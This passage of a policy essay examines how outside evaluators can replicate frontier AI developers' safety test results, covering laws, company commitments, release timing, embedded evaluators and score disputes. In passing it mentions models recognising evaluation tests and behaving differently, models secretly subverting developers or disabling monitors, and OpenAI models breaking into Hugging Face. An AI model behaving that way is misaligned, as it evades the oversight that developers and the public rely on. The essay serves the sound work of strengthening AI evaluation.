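Choosing purely by risk means checking A to E, which is worth 27.6. Choosing five of the eight at random is worth 18.6 on average, because the evaluator will often miss A or B. Checking A to D by risk and then drawing one of the other four at random is worth 26.8, which is 0.8, or about 3 per cent, less than choosing purely by risk.

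In exchange, the evaluator gets some protection against bad estimates. Suppose H's developer has made a serious mistake that nobody suspects, and the real chance that its result is wrong is 50 per cent. A check on H is then worth 15. An evaluator who chooses purely by risk will never check H, while the mixed plan has a one in four chance of checking it and is now worth about 30.5 on average. On these figures, the random draw breaks even if the chance that one of the three neglected models has an unsuspected fault of this size is a little under one in four.

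That is a fairly high bar, and an evaluator who trusts the estimates could reasonably prefer to choose by risk. But the calculation leaves out deterrence. Under the risk plan, if the developers of F, G and H can guess the ranking, they know that nobody will check them. The calculation also leaves out that random checks can slowly show how often ordinary results are wrong, which checks on suspicious results can't do. If 20 random checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or higher if the checks themselves miss some errors. Those 20 checks would take 40 weeks of work, so evaluators would have to pool their results.

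An evaluator could also cover every model by using quicker checks. Suppose re-analysing a developer's transcripts takes half a week and finds 20 per cent of dangerous errors. The evaluator could re-analyse all eight results in four weeks and use the remaining six weeks for independent measurements of A, B and C. The total is worth between 25.1 and 28.1, depending on how much the errors caught by the two methods overlap. This is about as good as choosing purely by risk, and no developer can count on being left out. The plan requires all eight developers to hand over their transcripts.

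Whichever plan the evaluator uses, the developers should not know the draw in advance. It is safest for each developer to submit its final results before someone outside all the companies makes the draw.

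## Rules and proposals: when outside replication should come before release

An evaluator can re-test a sample of developers' results, as the EPA does with cars, only if the developers hand over their models in time. Few rules require them to, and none of the policies and laws below specifically requires an outsider to re-run a developer's own test before release. People who want stronger rules disagree about which results outsiders should check, and when.

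### What developers have promised

Anthropic's safety policy provides for evaluations "by external parties as appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues note. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes outside evaluations in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate or feasible, so it could release a model without any outside test and still keep its promise.

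*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two criteria cover replication by third parties, one for tests of how dangerous a model is and one for tests of safeguards.

| Developer | Replication of danger tests | Replication of safeguard tests |
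|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, G42 | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver, Nvidia | 0% | 0% |

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. But even a high score wouldn't show that a company had promised to have its tests re-run, because a developer also gets credit for having outsiders do the testing instead. Anthropic earned its 50 per cent on safeguards by committing to publish evaluation materials, which helps anyone who wants to repeat a test but doesn't commit anyone to doing so. Anthropic released a new version of its policy while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study, so its scores may be out of date.

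### What the law requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Either a re-run or an independent measurement would satisfy that wording, but a review of the developer's documents probably would not. The Code also has a reproducibility requirement, which should give evaluators better records for a re-run but does not ensure that anyone does one.

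The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exemptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is already "proven comparably safe", or if it can't find any after reasonable efforts. The first exemption is sensible for small updates, but the comparison may rest on the developer's own measurements, which outside evaluators would otherwise have checked. The second is harder to avoid while there are so few evaluators, but it weakens the duty as more developers compete for them.

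An early draft of the Code was stricter about timing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which the EU's AI Office could carry out. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on a Future of Life Institute website, but the AI Act obligations it helps developers meet are mandatory.

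In the United States, the states have legislated first. California's and New York's laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

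Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the audit duty starts in January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6 per cent of that revenue for any developer covered.

The Illinois audit, which Cooley calls a move from transparency to verification, verifies a company's procedures much more than its measurements. The law requires a developer to publish its approach to using third parties, and the auditor checks that the developer has complied. If the published approach is to use outside testers "as appropriate", an auditor could find full compliance at a company that had used none. In the invented example of a model that passed 46 hacking tasks, the auditor could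 confirm that the company ran its test and applied its threshold without discovering that the grader was broken.

The Illinois disclosure rules may be more useful for replication. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. If a developer discloses that no third-party evaluators took part, its customers and insurers have a reason to ask why.

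The federal government has relied on voluntary access. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though an October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Early access allows independent measurement but does not guarantee it.

Three major bills before Congress would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while a draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

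| Rule | Outside check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' policies | Outside tests of no fixed kind | The company decides when to use them |
| EU Code | Re-run or independent measurement | Voluntary, with two exemptions |
| California and New York laws | Generally none, only disclosure | Readers depend on the developer's account |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly evidence review, covering compliance | Starts in 2028 |
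| US executive order | Early access, which allows independent measurement | Voluntary |
| Bills in Congress | Government evaluation, and in one bill approval before release | Not law |

### Outside testing as a condition of release

The experts who drafted the EU Code proposed testing before deployment, and Schiff's bill would make release depend on the government's approval. The best argument for such a condition is that mistakes are easiest to correct before release. A company that learns its score was too low can still add safeguards or wait. After release, criminals may already have used the model, and if it is open-weight, nobody can take it back from those who downloaded it. The company also has more reason to cooperate with evaluators while it waits to release. Volkswagen's diesels were already on the market when the road tests showed their high emissions, and the company spent more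 than a year offering other explanations.

A legal condition would also correct a problem with incentives. Suppose a dangerous error would cost society 100, but the company would bear only 10 of this in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the chance of such an error is 5 per cent and the chance that a replication would catch it is 60 per cent, replication is worth 3 to society but only 0.3 to the company. If replication costs 1, the company has a financial reason to decide that outside testing isn't "appropriate", even though society would gain from it.

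The main objection is the cost of delay, which also falls partly on other people. The time outside evaluators have had before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. In the example, if a four-week wait costs customers 4, perhaps because security teams can't yet use the model to repair their software, the total cost rises to 5. Replication is then no longer worthwhile, but a regulator who is blamed for accidents and not for delays might still insist on it.

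A deadline would limit how long replication could delay a release. The evaluator might have 20 working days, after which the company could release the model whether or not the evaluator had finished. The 20 days should start only when the evaluator has a working model and complete documentation, because otherwise a company could use up the time by handing them over slowly. A deadline doesn't solve the shortage of evaluators, though, and an unfinished test may miss the error it was meant to find.

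A legal requirement could also turn into a fixed official test. Developers would learn what the test contained, and models might learn to recognise it. To avoid this, a law could require an outside measurement but let the evaluator choose the tasks.

### Checking only the doubtful results

The Frontier Model Forum would concentrate replication on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. It suggests that targeted confirmation of the developer's work may be enough for models far from a threshold, while models near or above one might also need testing by other methods. The Forum presents this mainly as a description of its members' current and emerging practices rather than a standard.

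This approach makes good use of scarce evaluators. Suppose a developer has ten results. Two are close to a threshold, and each of these has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, compared with 3 per cent for each of the other eight. We would expect 0.4 dangerous errors among the two close results and 0.24 among the other eight. Checking only the two therefore covers 62.5 per cent of the expected errors with a fifth of the work, if all the checks take equally long.

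However, this calculation assumes that ordinary-looking results are wrong 3 per cent of the time. If the rate is 10 per cent, the eight unchecked results contain 0.8 expected errors, and checking the other two covers only a third of the expected errors. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for private safety tests.

The selection rule also relies on the number that may be wrong. If a broken harness makes a very capable model score far below the threshold, an evaluator who follows the rule will probably not replicate the result. The Forum could reply that such a low score from a strong new model would be surprising and therefore qualify for replication. That works if someone outside the company sees all the scores and decides which ones are surprising, but a developer who makes that decision can overlook a surprising score that suits it.

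Adding a few randomly chosen results would answer much of this objection. The Forum's other concern is that some tests rely on trade secrets or equipment that a company can't safely share. In those cases an exact re-run may be impossible, but an evaluator could still measure the same ability with different tasks.

### Examining the company instead of only the final model

Many researchers think that even a good test just before release covers too little. Apollo Research gives three reasons. A model can cause serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise the evaluator's test and behave differently. Re-running the developer's test on the final version would not solve any of these problems.

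*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes audits of whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second level soon for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so an audit could not currently rule out a deception like Volkswagen's.

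Embedded evaluators would provide similar scrutiny continuously. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, calls on every frontier company to host them. The signatories ask for several organisations at each company, with expertise in different risks, and for evaluators to be protected from retaliation for unflattering findings.

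Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. OpenAI is trying this. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. Apollo's team will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's intentions:

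- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are broader than a test score. One clear case of a model disabling a monitor would refute the claim about internal use, but evaluators could confirm the claim only if they knew that the records were complete and that they had searched them well.

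Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will spend four months on this work. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The obvious weakness of embedding is that the company doesn't have to wait for the team's findings. It can release a new model while the team is partway through a four-month study. Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions. The company and the public may also treat the team's presence as approval.

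Supporters can reply that embedding and a check before release work well together. A team that already knows the harness, the staff and the records should be able to re-run a key test much faster than outsiders who arrive two weeks before the launch, which would delay the release less. But the company or a law would still have to make release wait for the result. The AI Evaluator Forum calls embedding a complement to other outside oversight, so supporters can accept Apollo's criticism of late tests without abandoning those tests.

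### Release first, with disclosure and later checks

Under the remaining approach, a developer relies on its own tests, publishes the results, and lets outsiders check them after release. The California and New York laws come close to this, since they generally require assessment and disclosure rather than outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessments cannot replace a company's internal processes, though it does not go as far as this approach.

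There is a serious case for leaving outside replication until after release. Developers know their models best, and even Apollo Research concedes that outsiders can't feasibly learn as much about a company's training runs, so a late, hurried outside test may add little. After release, thousands of people can try the model with different tools and for different purposes, which makes it less likely that they all share one error. Epoch AI found the gap in o3's FrontierMath scores by testing the model after release, and no customer had to wait for the result. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can also restrict or withdraw it when someone finds a problem.

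Checking after release works well for errors that do little harm before someone notices them. An inflated mathematics score may mislead buyers for a few weeks, whereas a wrong score on a test of biological weapons knowledge could contribute to a disaster in that time. Later checks can also be slow. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for three years before the best-known outside study found that it missed most cases. Ordinary users also can't repeat the most important capability tests, because they have only the version with guardrails.

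A developer could reduce the danger by releasing a model in stages, first to a small group of known customers and then, after outside checks, to everyone else. This resembles testing before release, except that some customers get the benefits early. Staging can't make an open-weight release safe, since anyone who obtains the files can pass them on.

Disclosure also has to be detailed enough for someone to act on. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A vague policy is hard to violate, so the threat of a fine may encourage companies to promise less.

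### Release may be the wrong moment

Most of these proposals treat public release as the key decision, but companies now use their strongest models internally first, often to do research or write production code. For example, a check before public release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

Another advantage of checking a model before wide internal use is that a week's delay would mostly affect the company, because the public is not yet waiting for the model. The company will object that the delay would seriously hurt its own research, and in a close race it may be right. It could also avoid the check by giving access to a few more employees each day and never declaring that wide use had begun. A rule would need a clear trigger, such as the day most employees can use the model, which METR used to date Anthropic's unreleased models.

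The best time to test depends on the claim, and some results can't be checked that early. The company may not finish its safeguards until shortly before release, so an outsider who tests them months in advance will be testing a different version. After release, new tools can make the same model more capable. UK AISI suggests testing when a model beats the previous best in training or use, when the developer changes the system significantly, and when outside research makes new abilities available.

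| Moment | Decision | Result to check |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Whether to change or stop the training | Whether training rewards deception |
| Before wide internal use | Which employees and AI agents may use the model, and for what | Dangerous abilities, tendencies and internal monitoring |
| Before public release | Whether the safeguards are good enough | Safeguard tests on the final version |
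| After a major change | Whether earlier conclusions still hold | Abilities with the new tools or settings |

The Illinois law requires a developer's published framework to address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But if a company is audited every January, its staff could start using a new model in February and continue for eleven months before the next audit. The EU Code calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents.

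Under continuous assessment, a finding can go out of date without anyone noticing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. For a test score, these conditions would include the model version, the harness and the safeguards. If the developer gave the model a new tool, a score of 18 per cent against a threshold of 25 per cent would lapse until someone repeated the test. Developers change their systems constantly, so the rule would need to specify which changes matter, and the developer shouldn't decide that alone.

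### When the two measurements disagree

Suppose a developer scores its model at 20 per cent, an outside evaluator scores it at 28, and the threshold is 25. A rule that requires replication but doesn't cover such disagreements leaves the decision with the company. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy, which makes the company's leadership "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The Anthropic policy they examined gave the final decision to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. None of the twelve developers promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

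Most proposals deal with how to report a disagreement. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have direct access to the company's board, and wants companies to encourage them to explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee accountable for the company's response and have serious unresolved concerns escalated to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

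These are good ways to make a disagreement visible, but they don't settle which score the company should act on in the meantime. The EPA has a simple answer for cars, which is that its own result becomes the official one. This would be harder to justify for AI, because an outsider's harness can also be faulty and few evaluators have the EPA's experience or legal authority. A more suitable procedure might have four steps:

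1. Before testing, the developer and the evaluator agree how large a difference matters and how they will count refusals, cheating and broken tasks.
2. If their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the company acts on the more dangerous one for the time being.
3. Each side runs the other's test on the same version of the model. If the evaluator gets 20 per cent with the developer's harness and the developer gets 28 with the evaluator's, the harness is the likely cause.
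4. If they still disagree after a fixed period, a body that neither side controls decides, and both scores become public.

The second step will often mean adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose they cost a fifth as much as the loss from acting on a falsely safe result. If they would prevent that loss completely, the company should add them whenever the more dangerous result has more than a 20 per cent chance of being right. An evaluator's result can meet that threshold even if the evaluator is no more reliable than the developer.

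If any single alarm triggers safeguards, however, false alarms become more common as the number of evaluators grows. If three independent evaluators each raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent. Companies might respond by inviting fewer evaluators. The third step limits the damage, because once both sides can see the transcripts, they should be able to resolve a false alarm caused by a faulty grader within days. Disputes over safeguards may be settled even faster, because an evaluator who has broken them can give the developer the prompts to try.

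Disputes about a model's tendencies will take longer. Both sides may agree that a model did something suspicious but disagree about why, and the best explanation may come from the staff who trained it. Under the OpenAI pilot, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that the dispute was unresolved, but they might not see the evidence they needed to judge who was right.
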